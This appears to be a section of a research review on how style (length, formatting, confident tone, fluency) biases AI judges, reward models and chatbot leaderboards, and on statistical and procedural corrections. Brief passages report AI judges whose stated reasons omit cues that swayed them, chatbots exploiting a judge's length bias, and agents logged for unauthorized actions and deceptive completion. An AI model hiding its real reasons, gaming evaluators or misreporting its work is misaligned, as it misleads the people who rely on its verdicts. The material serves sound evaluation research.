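The low figures for harmless edits are partly a result of the study's design. To compare judges fairly, the researchers set each judge's cutoff so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of these edits. The percentages also don't show whether judges favored the more formal or less formal version. Still, 5.3% is consistent with a judge that mostly ignores register, and this is one of the few comparisons here in which people had confirmed that the claims stayed the same.

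The results for hedges and intensifiers are more worrying. If a study found that a method may improve results, saying that it does improve them overstates the finding. On average, removing a hedge left the judges' verdicts unchanged about four times out of five, even though annotators had confirmed that these edits strengthened the claims. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive of the seven judges, missed half of the edits that made a claim more forceful.

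An AI judge can therefore fail to penalize a confident tone even if it isn't biased toward confidence. An answer that overstates its evidence gets the same mark as one that states it correctly, so training a model on those marks does not reward it for keeping its hedges. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that crowdworkers overlooked most of the errors in authoritative texts, though the researchers were counting factual errors rather than overstatements.

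### Complexity and readability in ordinary answers

The association between complex language and AI judges' choices in *JudgeProfile* comes from a much larger study, with 21 judges and 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge first chose the better answer overall. In separate requests, it then compared the two answers on 87 attributes, one at a time. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the overall choice from the comparisons:

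P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(k + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)))

Here each d records which answer the judge thinks has more of an attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, and k allows for any preference the judge has for one position. The formula predicts about 82% of the judges' choices. The weights are stable when the researchers refit them on different halves of the data but vary from judge to judge.

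Readability and linguistic complexity both correlate with being chosen, but other qualities that accompany them may be the cause. Suppose a judge always picks the more detailed answer and ignores vocabulary. If the more detailed answer is also the more technical one in 80 of 100 pairs, the judge will pick the more technical answer 80% of the time.

Fitting all 87 attributes together should help separate the effect of detail from that of technicality. But if the judge makes errors when comparing detail, some of the effect of detail will show up in the weights of attributes that accompany it. The same judge also makes both the attribute comparisons and the verdict, so if an answer impresses it for some other reason, it may call that answer more readable as well, even in a separate request. The weights describe how judges' verdicts vary with their other opinions. Testing whether vocabulary affects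 the verdicts requires an experiment that changes the vocabulary.

The association between verbosity and preference depends on the data. Preferred answers tended to be wordier in Nectar, a collection with AI-generated preferences, but less wordy in another collection with labels from benchmarks. The collections also contain different questions, so this doesn't prove that AI raters overvalue length, but it does show that wordiness isn't a reliable sign of a good answer.

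Even when two judges chose different winners, they gave the same answer to 86% of the attribute comparisons. Agreement was much lower on some of the attributes that matter most, at 64% for factual accuracy and 66% for the correctness of the final answer. An evaluator that can't tell which answer is correct has more reason to rely on qualities it can assess.

### Predictable text

AI judges may have their own version of processing fluency. A language model assigns a probability to each word in a text, given the words before it. Perplexity sums up how surprising the whole text is to the model:

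perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability of each word. If every word had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, and if every word had a probability of 1/20, it would be 20. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes work by Wataoka and colleagues suggesting that judges favor text with low perplexity. This could help explain why models tend to prefer their own answers, which they naturally find predictable.

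If this is right, AI judges should favor polished answers and mark down those with long, unusual synonyms, as the fluency account predicts people will. A field's usual jargon might do no harm, because the terms are predictable to a model trained on many papers in the field, much as they are easy for an expert. Predictability might also partly explain why AI judges prefer markdown, since chatbots write so much of it. These are guesses. Predictable text may also be better text, and perplexity depends on the whole answer, so a preference for low perplexity could reflect content as well as wording.

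### Cues that judges don't mention

AI judges usually give reasons for their verdicts, but a judge that cites only accuracy and completeness may still have been influenced by style. The paired test can show whether it was. If adding a cue changes the verdict but the judge never mentions the cue, its stated reasons are incomplete.

Jiayi Ye and colleagues describe some biases that show up in an AI judge's stated reasons and others that don't. Judges sometimes praised an answer for its citations, even invented ones, so reading their reasons would have exposed the problem. But in a few case studies, a judge gave an answer a higher score when told it was a refined version of an earlier one, and never mentioned the refinement. On average, four of the six judges gave scores 1% or 2% higher when they knew an answer's history, and the other two gave lower scores.

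In a more direct test, Marioriyad and colleagues (cited by Jianlin Chen and colleagues) added irrelevant information about where an answer came from. The judges followed these cues in their verdicts but never acknowledged them in their explanations.

Judges can still recognize a cue when asked to look for it. When Jiayi Ye and colleagues asked two models to look for bias in a judging task, GPT-4-Turbo identified verbosity in 90% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 100%. But a judge that can spot padding when prompted may not mention it when explaining a verdict. People do something similar, since raters often don't know what influenced them. An AI judge's detailed, well-organized explanation, however, may itself be polish that makes its verdict seem more trustworthy.

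### Agreement with human raters

Developers usually check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters. High agreement means that the judge is a good substitute for the raters, but not that it is free of biases they share. If both favor polished answers, that bias increases their agreement.

The hypothetical study of 1,000 pairs from the account of reward models makes this concrete. In each pair one answer was right and one wrong, and the raters chose the right one 70% of the time and the more polished one 65% of the time. Here is how three imaginary AI judges would do on the same pairs:

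| AI judge | Agrees with the raters | Picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every choice the raters made | 100% | 70% |
| Always picks the right answer | 70% | 100% |
| Always picks the more polished answer | 65% | 50% |

A developer who selected a judge by agreement would choose the copycat. The perfect judge would look only slightly better than one whose verdicts don't depend on accuracy.

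According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), earlier experiments found that fake references and rich formatting sway both human raters and AI judges. This is also a problem for Soumik's comparison with human choices, because a judge that favors markdown exactly as much as people do would appear to have no bias. GPT-4o did well in that comparison, but matching two people's formatting preferences isn't evidence that it can reject a well-formatted wrong answer.

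Jianlin Chen and colleagues tested how well surface features alone could predict the labels that developers use to check AI judges. Their predictors used length, punctuation, formatting, patterns of letters and counts of hedging words. The predictors could not tell whether an answer was correct, but they matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. Raters may have chosen answers based on these features, or better answers may have tended to look different. Either way, a judge could match many of the human votes without understanding the answers.

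Questions with known right answers are safer to use. Norman and colleagues compared judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose labels depend on objective correctness. They used kappa to measure agreement because it corrects for chance.

| | Agreement with human votes (MT-Bench) | Agreement with correct answers (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 |
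| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |

These four judges agree with human votes at almost the same rate, but Claude Opus 4.6 is far ahead on correctness. Llama 3.3 70B drops from 5th of the 21 judges on human votes to 20th on correctness. The two sets of questions also differ in difficulty, so the human votes aren't the only reason for the contrast. But someone choosing a judge by its agreement with people would have had little reason to prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to Llama.

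Developers often report agreement as a plain percentage, which looks much better than kappa. The same 21 judges matched between 79% and 85% of human votes on MT-Bench. Chance explains only part of the gap between these percentages and the kappas, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If judges matched a third of the votes by chance, 83% agreement would give a kappa of (0.83 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.75. The rest of the gap probably arises because the percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, while the kappas seem to include them.

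Using questions with known right answers doesn't remove the problem by itself, because the right answers may also look different from the wrong ones. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, was designed to keep the better answer from being longer than the worse one. According to Jianlin Chen and colleagues, always choosing the shorter answer is therefore correct in 59.7% of pairs. A model biased towards brevity would get a better score than it deserved. RM-Bench avoids most of this by presenting every pair in three levels of style, so that the right answer is sometimes plain and sometimes elaborate. Surface features predicted its labels only 54.7% of the time, the closest to chance of the four paired-answer benchmarks that the researchers tested.

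## Removing style from scores by statistics

After evaluators have judged the outputs, developers can estimate how much style influenced the scores and subtract that amount. They usually do this with regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome.

### The Bradley–Terry model with style terms

Leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry formula with one strength, θ, for each chatbot in place of a score for each answer. The corrected version adds a term for style:

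P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB + γ·Δstyle)

σ is the logistic function from the original formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Δstyle is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and γ is the weight of that difference in evaluators' choices. The fitted strengths estimate how the chatbots would compare if their answers had the same style.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and A's answers are always one unit longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to a logit of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. If γ is 0.25, subtracting the effect of length leaves 0.155. Since σ(0.155) is about 0.54, A would win about 54% of the time at equal length. On the Elo scale, A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 27.

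These comparisons couldn't reveal γ by themselves. If A's answer is always the longer one, A may be winning because it is better or because it is longer. The estimate has to come from comparisons in which the gap in length varies, such as these:

| A's answer is | A wins |
|---|---|
| One unit longer | 60% |
| The same length | 54% |
| One unit shorter | 48% |

Each step changes the logit by γ = 0.25. Leaderboards pool this kind of evidence across many chatbots, usually assuming that γ is the same for all of them.

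### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) is a website where users see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. LMSYS, the research group that ran it, introduced style control in *Does style matter?* (2024). Style control adds four features to the regression that turns votes into scores: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

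For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts as only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescaled the results, presumably to units of one standard deviation, so that the coefficients could be compared.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
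|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Length mattered most. Between two equally strong chatbots, an answer one unit longer would win 56% of the time, and an answer with one unit more lists would win 51%. The estimated effect of lists more than tripled when LMSYS left length out, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. Each estimate therefore depends on which other features are in the regression.

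Effects of this size were enough to reorder the leaderboard, where many chatbots were nearly tied:

| Chatbot | Rank without style control | Rank with it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Length had an even more visible effect on a newer leaderboard. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. After Scale AI controlled for length, Markdown formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest answers, dropped from first to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat moved from second to first.

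Scale AI also found a case where a style correction is easy to defend. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through the API that Scale AI used, so their answers had less formatting than other models' answers. Adjusting for Markdown alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth, but the rise disappeared once Scale AI adjusted for all three features.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, and LMArena has released the code behind them. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to plain Bradley–Terry as its default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. A γ estimated on one kind of question may be wrong for another.

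In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt a user's conversation with a single chatbot. These votes favored the answer on the left and favored chatbots from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias. The method works for any influence on votes that someone has noticed and can record.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

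The AlpacaEval benchmark uses an AI judge in place of human voters. The judge, built on GPT-4 Turbo, takes a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions and compares them with those of a baseline chatbot, also GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot's score is its win rate.

A chatbot could raise this score by writing more. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what each win rate would be if the chatbot's answers were as long as the baseline's. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

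P(chatbot beats baseline) = σ(θ + φ·tanh(Δlength / s) + ψ·d)

where θ is the chatbot's strength relative to the baseline, s is the standard deviation of the differences in length, and d describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline. The weights φ and ψ are specific to each chatbot, whereas Arena's γ is shared. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, and a difference of three counts as nearly 1, the maximum. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions.

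The table shows win rates, in percent, for two chatbots under three instructions about length:

| | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The correction removed most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from writing at length. But Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher when asked for detail than when asked to be concise. Some length bias may have remained after the correction, or Claude's detailed answers may have been better.

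Chatbots with short answers gained the most places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback fell the most, which fits the suspicion that some developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

After the correction, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots, an improvement just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena had no style control when Dubois and colleagues made this comparison, so its ranking included people's own preference for longer answers. The higher correlation suggests that the AI judge had favored length more than people do, but it can't show that the corrected scores are free of a bias that people share.

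### Corrections inside reward models

A corrected leaderboard doesn't change how chatbots write unless developers respond to it. To keep a style bias out of training, they have to correct the reward model or the training formula.

One way is to split the reward in two. Dubois and colleagues describe work by Wei Shen and by Lichang Chen, each with colleagues, in which a reward model predicts an answer's length at the same time as its reward, so that the two can be separated. In Chen's version:

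1. The reward model gives each answer a quality score and a length score.
2. The sum of the two has to predict which answer raters chose.
3. Training pushes the length score to follow the answer's length and the quality score to be unrelated to it.
4. The developer discards the length score and trains the chatbot on the quality score.

This does the same job as fitting γ·Δlength and then setting it to zero. Ryan Park and colleagues extended the idea to DPO, which has no reward model, by putting the style term into the training formula:

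P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(m + α·Δlength)

where m measures how far training has shifted the chatbot towards the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and α sets the strength of the correction. When the chosen answer is longer, the length term already explains part of the choice, so the chatbot has less to gain from becoming wordier.

Developers can also add training pairs that differ only in style, but the label on these pairs matters a great deal. Always marking the version with the unwanted feature as worse, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, can overshoot. Suppose that a developer takes the hypothetical 1,000 comparisons used earlier to explain reward models, adds 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, one more polished than the other, and refits the model:

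| Label on the added pairs | Points for being right | Points for being polished |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs added | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Tie | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Polished answer always worse | 0.98 | −0.81 |

Adding more ties brings the reward for polish closer to zero. Marking the polished answer as worse turns the bonus into a penalty of about the same size. In this example, 300 such pairs would have canceled the bonus exactly, but a developer can't easily know the right number in advance.

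Liu, Miao and colleagues edited a reward model after it had been trained. This approach needs no new labels, but removing a misleading cue doesn't give the model a better one.

### Features that are hard to count

Regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured. Length, bullet points and some aspects of complexity, such as sentence length and reading grade, are easy to measure. Andy Liu (2026) included sentence length and reading grade in a regression on 140,000 Arena votes and found that word count was the strongest predictor.

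Because tone requires a judgment, in 2025 Arena had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Arena then added tone and the number of emojis to the regression. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The four original features had therefore left out something that affected votes.

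Before any correction, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. For those users, the negative tone was part of a good answer, but a correction for tone would count it as style.

These labels also don't capture an authoritative manner. Arena's neutral category covers answers that are "calm, factual, straightforward, objective", which could describe a carefully hedged answer or a false claim stated flatly. Needless jargon is even harder to measure. A program can count rare words, but whether a technical term is needless depends on the question and on who is asking. Developers could have an AI model label needless jargon, but that model's mistakes would affect the correction.

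Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, tried to reduce bias without naming any particular feature. They had ten language models judge one another's answers and gave each judge its own Elo ranking. After a comparison, an Elo score normally changes by

K × (result − expected result)

where K is a constant. Zhang and colleagues instead had a small neural network choose K and soften the result for each comparison. Its inputs were numerical summaries of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same request. They trained the network to bring each judge's scores closer to the average of all the judges. On 100 new prompts, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

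This method works best on biases that differ from judge to judge, such as a judge's preference for its own answers. Zhang and colleagues concede that if most judges are biased towards verbosity, the average will be too, and their method may reinforce the bias. It could even make a good judge worse. For example, pulling GPT-4o towards the average of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* would probably increase its formatting bias.

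### When longer answers are better

Style control assumes that the style feature adds nothing of value. That is true of padding but not of length in general, since some answers are longer because they say more.

Suppose voters don't care about length but do care whether an answer about a medicine includes an important warning. Answers with the warning are one unit longer and win 56% of the time against otherwise equal answers without it. The regression will estimate a γ of 0.25, just as it would if voters liked padding, and the correction will remove the credit chatbots earned for including the warning. Collecting more votes won't help, because a preference for length and a preference for the warning would produce the same votes. Telling them apart requires checking each answer for the warning, or varying length while keeping the content fixed.

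LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps could make an answer both longer and better. The coefficient for lists suggests how large the error could be. It fell by about 70% once the regression included length, and the coefficient for length might also fall if Arena could measure how much useful detail an answer contains.

AI judges can also have good reasons to prefer longer answers. Besides padding answers, Soumik cut some short, and all five judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. The complete version was the better choice, although an answer that stops partway is easy to spot. A correction based on length alone can't separate a preference for padding from a preference for complete answers.

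A developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving only the best ones intact, at around the baseline's length. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A simple length correction raised it to 25.9%, because nearly all the losses came with very short answers and the formula attributed them to length. The researchers then added a penalty on large values of φ, so that the formula would attribute poor results to θ first. That reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. With a cruder correction, which averages a chatbot's win rates on its longer and its shorter answers, the trick added about 41 points.

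Scale AI's correction for loading time may have overreached in a similar way. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models were slow because they were reasoning before they answered. The versions of Claude that did this beat the versions that didn't on difficult prompts, though not consistently on easier ones. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning from second place to seventh. If the reasoning improved its answers, part of that drop was a penalty for quality. (With all three corrections together, it came third.)

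The uncorrected and corrected rankings are best read side by side. The corrected ranking is closer to the truth if length has no value of its own, but the uncorrected one is closer if longer answers win only because they contain more of what people need. The choice of ranking hardly matters for a chatbot that does well in both, as ChatGPT-4o did in 2024.

### Accuracy after the correction

Even after a perfect style correction, a ranking would still measure voters' preferences, not accuracy. Suppose two chatbots write in the same style, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. If voters can't tell which answers are right, each chatbot will win about half of the comparisons between them. There is no difference in style to remove, so the corrected ranking will also show a tie.

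The correction is also the same for right and wrong answers. Suppose raters notice 60% of the errors in plain answers but only 20% of those in polished ones. Subtracting a fixed amount for polish lowers the scores of all polished answers equally, which offsets the raters' leniency but doesn't identify the errors they missed. To model how polish hides errors, a researcher would need a term for the combination of polish and error. That requires knowing which answers are wrong, in which case the researcher could score accuracy directly.

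*Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) compared AI judges' preferences with more concrete measures of model alignment and found no correlation. Adjusting such preferences for length might make them fairer to terse chatbots, but they still wouldn't measure the qualities the judges overlooked.

Arena has begun to measure some of those qualities separately. Its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, records failures such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion in sessions where AI agents carry out real tasks. This comes closer to checking what a system did than asking users which answer they preferred.

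## Changing what evaluators see and do

Statistical corrections adjust verdicts after evaluators have given them, so they can't reveal errors that nobody noticed. Developers can also change the evaluation itself by giving AI judges different instructions, giving people an easy way to check answers, or replacing the overall verdict with narrower questions.

### Prompts and procedures for AI judges

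The simplest prompt shows an AI judge two answers and asks which is better. For *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared this bare prompt with several alternatives:

- Rubric: the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and also gives a verdict.
- Step-by-step reasoning: the judge writes out an analysis before its verdict.
- Swapped order: the judge compares the pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie.
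- Repeated votes: the judge gives three verdicts, at different levels of randomness, and the majority wins.
- Combined method: the judge uses the rubric and step-by-step reasoning together, in both orders.

Prompts with the rubric or the reasoning cost about as much to run as the bare prompt. Swapping the order and the combined method each double the cost, and taking three votes triples it. The table shows the percentage of 400 MT-Bench pairs on which each judge's verdict matched the human one.

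| | Bare prompt | Swapped order | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

The combined method raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude corrected 69 of its earlier mistakes and made 23 new ones. Agreement hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but the experiment used 400 pairs, too few to reliably detect gains smaller than about four or five points. Even at double the cost, Flash came to about $1 per 1,000 comparisons, against $15 for Claude.

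Part of Flash's gain may come from ties. People called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, and a judge got credit for those pairs only if it called a tie too. With the bare prompt, Flash called 17 ties, so it missed at least 80 of the 97. The combined method records a tie whenever the two orders produce different verdicts, and it raised Flash's ties to 65. Extra ties can't explain Claude's gain, because Claude's ties fell from 98 to 50.

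Soumik also ran the methods on about 200 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. This comes closer to testing whether a judge can reject an appealing wrong answer.

| | Bare prompt | Swapped order | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
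| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

Step-by-step reasoning never lowered a judge's score here, and it raised Claude's a lot. Swapping the order of the answers lowered every judge's score because it produced more ties, and a tie is always wrong when one answer is clearly better. This scoring is a little harsh because it counts a tie as no better than choosing the worse answer. A developer who sends ties to a person for review might prefer swapping.

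Taking the majority of a judge's repeated votes cancels out random slips but not a steady preference, because it makes the judge's usual choice more likely to win, whether or not that choice is good. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of preferring the more polished of two equally good answers each time it compares them. If its votes are independent, the majority of three will favor the polished answer about 78% of the time.

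### Style bias under the same methods

An evaluator's agreement with people can rise without its style bias falling. Under the combined method, Claude's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points, but its bias score for headings and bullet points also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias score stayed about the same (0.76 and 0.74), and Llama's fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.35.

Step-by-step reasoning did better on this measure, lowering Claude's score to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.60, but both judges still strongly preferred formatted answers.

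The combined method also increased the preference for padded answers in four of the five judges. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to 0.28, and Claude's from −0.12 to 0.14. With only 50 pairs, chance could explain any one of these changes, but the results give no sign that the method reduces verbosity bias. The rubric may encourage it, because a longer answer can look more complete and more deeply reasoned.

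### A protocol for validating judges

Norman and colleagues propose five checks for developers to run before they rely on an AI judge:

1. Report agreement with human labels as kappa or a similar measure that corrects for chance, alongside any percentage.
2. Show each pair in both orders, and report how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half.
3. Repeat the test at least three times with randomness set to zero, without reusing saved responses.
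4. Use at least two benchmarks, one with labels based on preference and one with labels based on correctness.
5. If the judge's verdicts are almost identical each time (a reliability above 0.95), make sure its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

The fifth check is needed because a judge can be consistently wrong. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it chose the answer in its favored position about 69% of the time. Testing consistency on more than one benchmark also matters. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 8% of MT-Bench pairs but 25% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

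None of the five checks tests for style bias. A judge that always picked the answer with more bullet points would give the same verdict every time and in both orders, so it would do very well on the second, third and fifth. The benchmark of correct answers would expose the bias only if the wrong answers had more bullet points. Developers could add a sixth check that uses pairs in which the wrong answer is better written.

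### Ratings from inside the judge

An AI judge may give an inaccurate score because it failed to recognize an answer's quality or because its score didn't reflect what it recognized. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of the second problem in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5, and recorded each model's internal activity just before it gave a score.

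The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding patterns in a model's internal numbers, to break this activity into features. A few dozen features tracked experts' ratings of the summaries. They then used 1,280 summaries to fit a probe, a simple formula that predicts the experts' rating from those features, and tested it on the other 320. The table shows agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement and a negative number means systematic disagreement.

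| | Gemma 3: its score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: its score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency (well-formed sentences) | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |

The probe did better in five of these six comparisons. The exception was Gemma 3 on consistency with the source, the criterion closest to accuracy. The largest gains were for fluency, where the judges' own scores were worse than chance. The rubric may partly explain those scores, because it required text without formatting problems and every summary was in lowercase.

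The comparison also gives the probe an advantage. The probe was trained on 1,280 expert ratings, so it learned how strictly the experts mark, while the judge had only the rubric. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning the experts' scale rather than from knowledge the judge had but did not report.

This method requires access to a model's internal activity, so developers can't use it with judges they reach only through an API. A probe would also learn any style bias in the ratings it is fitted to. Developers could reduce that risk by fitting the probe to answers of known accuracy, with right and wrong ones written equally well.

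### Warnings and disclaimers

For human readers, a warning is the easiest remedy to apply. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed each of 419 Americans 18 answers from GPT-3.5. Six were true, six slightly false and six very false. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

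| | No warning | Warning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | +0.02 |
| Slightly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | −0.16 |
| Very false | 2.56 | 2.30 | −0.26 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers without changing ratings of true ones, so it helped people tell them apart. But the effect was small. Even with the warning, people rated the slightly false answers above the middle of the scale.

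The false answers were also easier to suspect than many real errors. GPT-3.5's slightly false version of an answer about the sun's color began with "Surprisingly" and called the sun pale violet. The very false version described the color as a secret guarded by space agencies. A warning might help people notice sensational writing like this but help less with a calm, professional answer that has one wrong number.

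In a preregistered German experiment, a disclaimer had no significant effect on how much 508 adults trusted a chatbot or believed its information. Everyone read the same conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen, but some first read a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. More than half failed a question about whether they had been told about the data sources, but excluding them didn't change the result.

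These two results are compatible. The sunscreen information in the German experiment was correct, and the warning in Nahar and colleagues' experiment didn't change ratings of correct answers either. The German experiment therefore can't show whether a disclaimer would help people reject errors.

Neither experiment varied the style of the answers or warned people that good prose could mislead them, though telling people which feature was misleading seemed to help in the rhyme experiments.

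### Verification tools

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested a more active remedy as part of their Penn State experiment on conversational tone, in which an AI assistant gave everyone false health information. Each participant used one of four versions of the interface:

- no way to verify the information
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that they had to click to check the information before continuing
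- the same kind of button, but optional

The icon alone didn't make people more skeptical. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. According to McVerry, nearly half of the people who had a choice used the tool.

People who chose to click may have already been more suspicious, which would exaggerate the benefit of the optional tool. The required check avoids this problem because everyone had to click. An optional tool also doesn't help people who ignore it. If checking reduced acceptance of a false answer from 60% to 20%, and half of users checked, overall acceptance would fall only to 40%.

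Because the assistant never gave a true answer, the experiment can't show whether the tool would reassure people about true answers, as it should, or make them doubt those answers.

### Web search beside the chatbot

Many chatbot users don't look things up elsewhere, even when they can. Yazan and colleagues put a web search button beside their chatbot and recorded which pages their 199 participants visited. Of these participants, 82 checked ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no significant difference to whether people checked it.

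Visiting more websites wasn't associated with higher accuracy, but consulting other AI tools was. This doesn't show whether web search helps, because there was no comparison group without it. The questions were also unusually hard to look up, since the chatbot's wrong answers were the most common misleading answers in search results.

Searching online can make people's judgments less accurate. Yazan and colleagues describe five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online were 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. Someone who searches with the words of a false claim may find other pages that repeat it.

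Links in the answer make checking easier, but few people click on them. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which people who clicked on an answer's links made more accurate decisions. Degachi and colleagues gave 57 people a health chatbot with one of two personas that differed in warmth and formality. The persona influenced how often people used the source pages. The study was small, but it suggests that a chatbot's style could encourage checking as well as discourage it.

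An AI assistant can also help people check claims, but it may weaken their ability to do so alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people judged over a month whether news items were real. Their performance improved by 21% on average while they discussed the items with an AI system, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%. Boredom may explain some of the decline, but a company that gives its raters an AI assistant should also test them without it occasionally.

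### Rewriting both answers in one plain style

If style misleads evaluators who compare two answers, a developer could remove the differences in style first. A language model would rewrite both answers in the same plain prose, at a similar length and without headings, and the evaluators would see only the rewritten versions.

The main danger is that rewriting changes the content. Even padding changed the meaning of many scientific claims in Jianlin Chen and colleagues' study, and a model that simplifies answers could drop a hedge or a necessary condition. It could also correct an error, which would make a bad answer look good.

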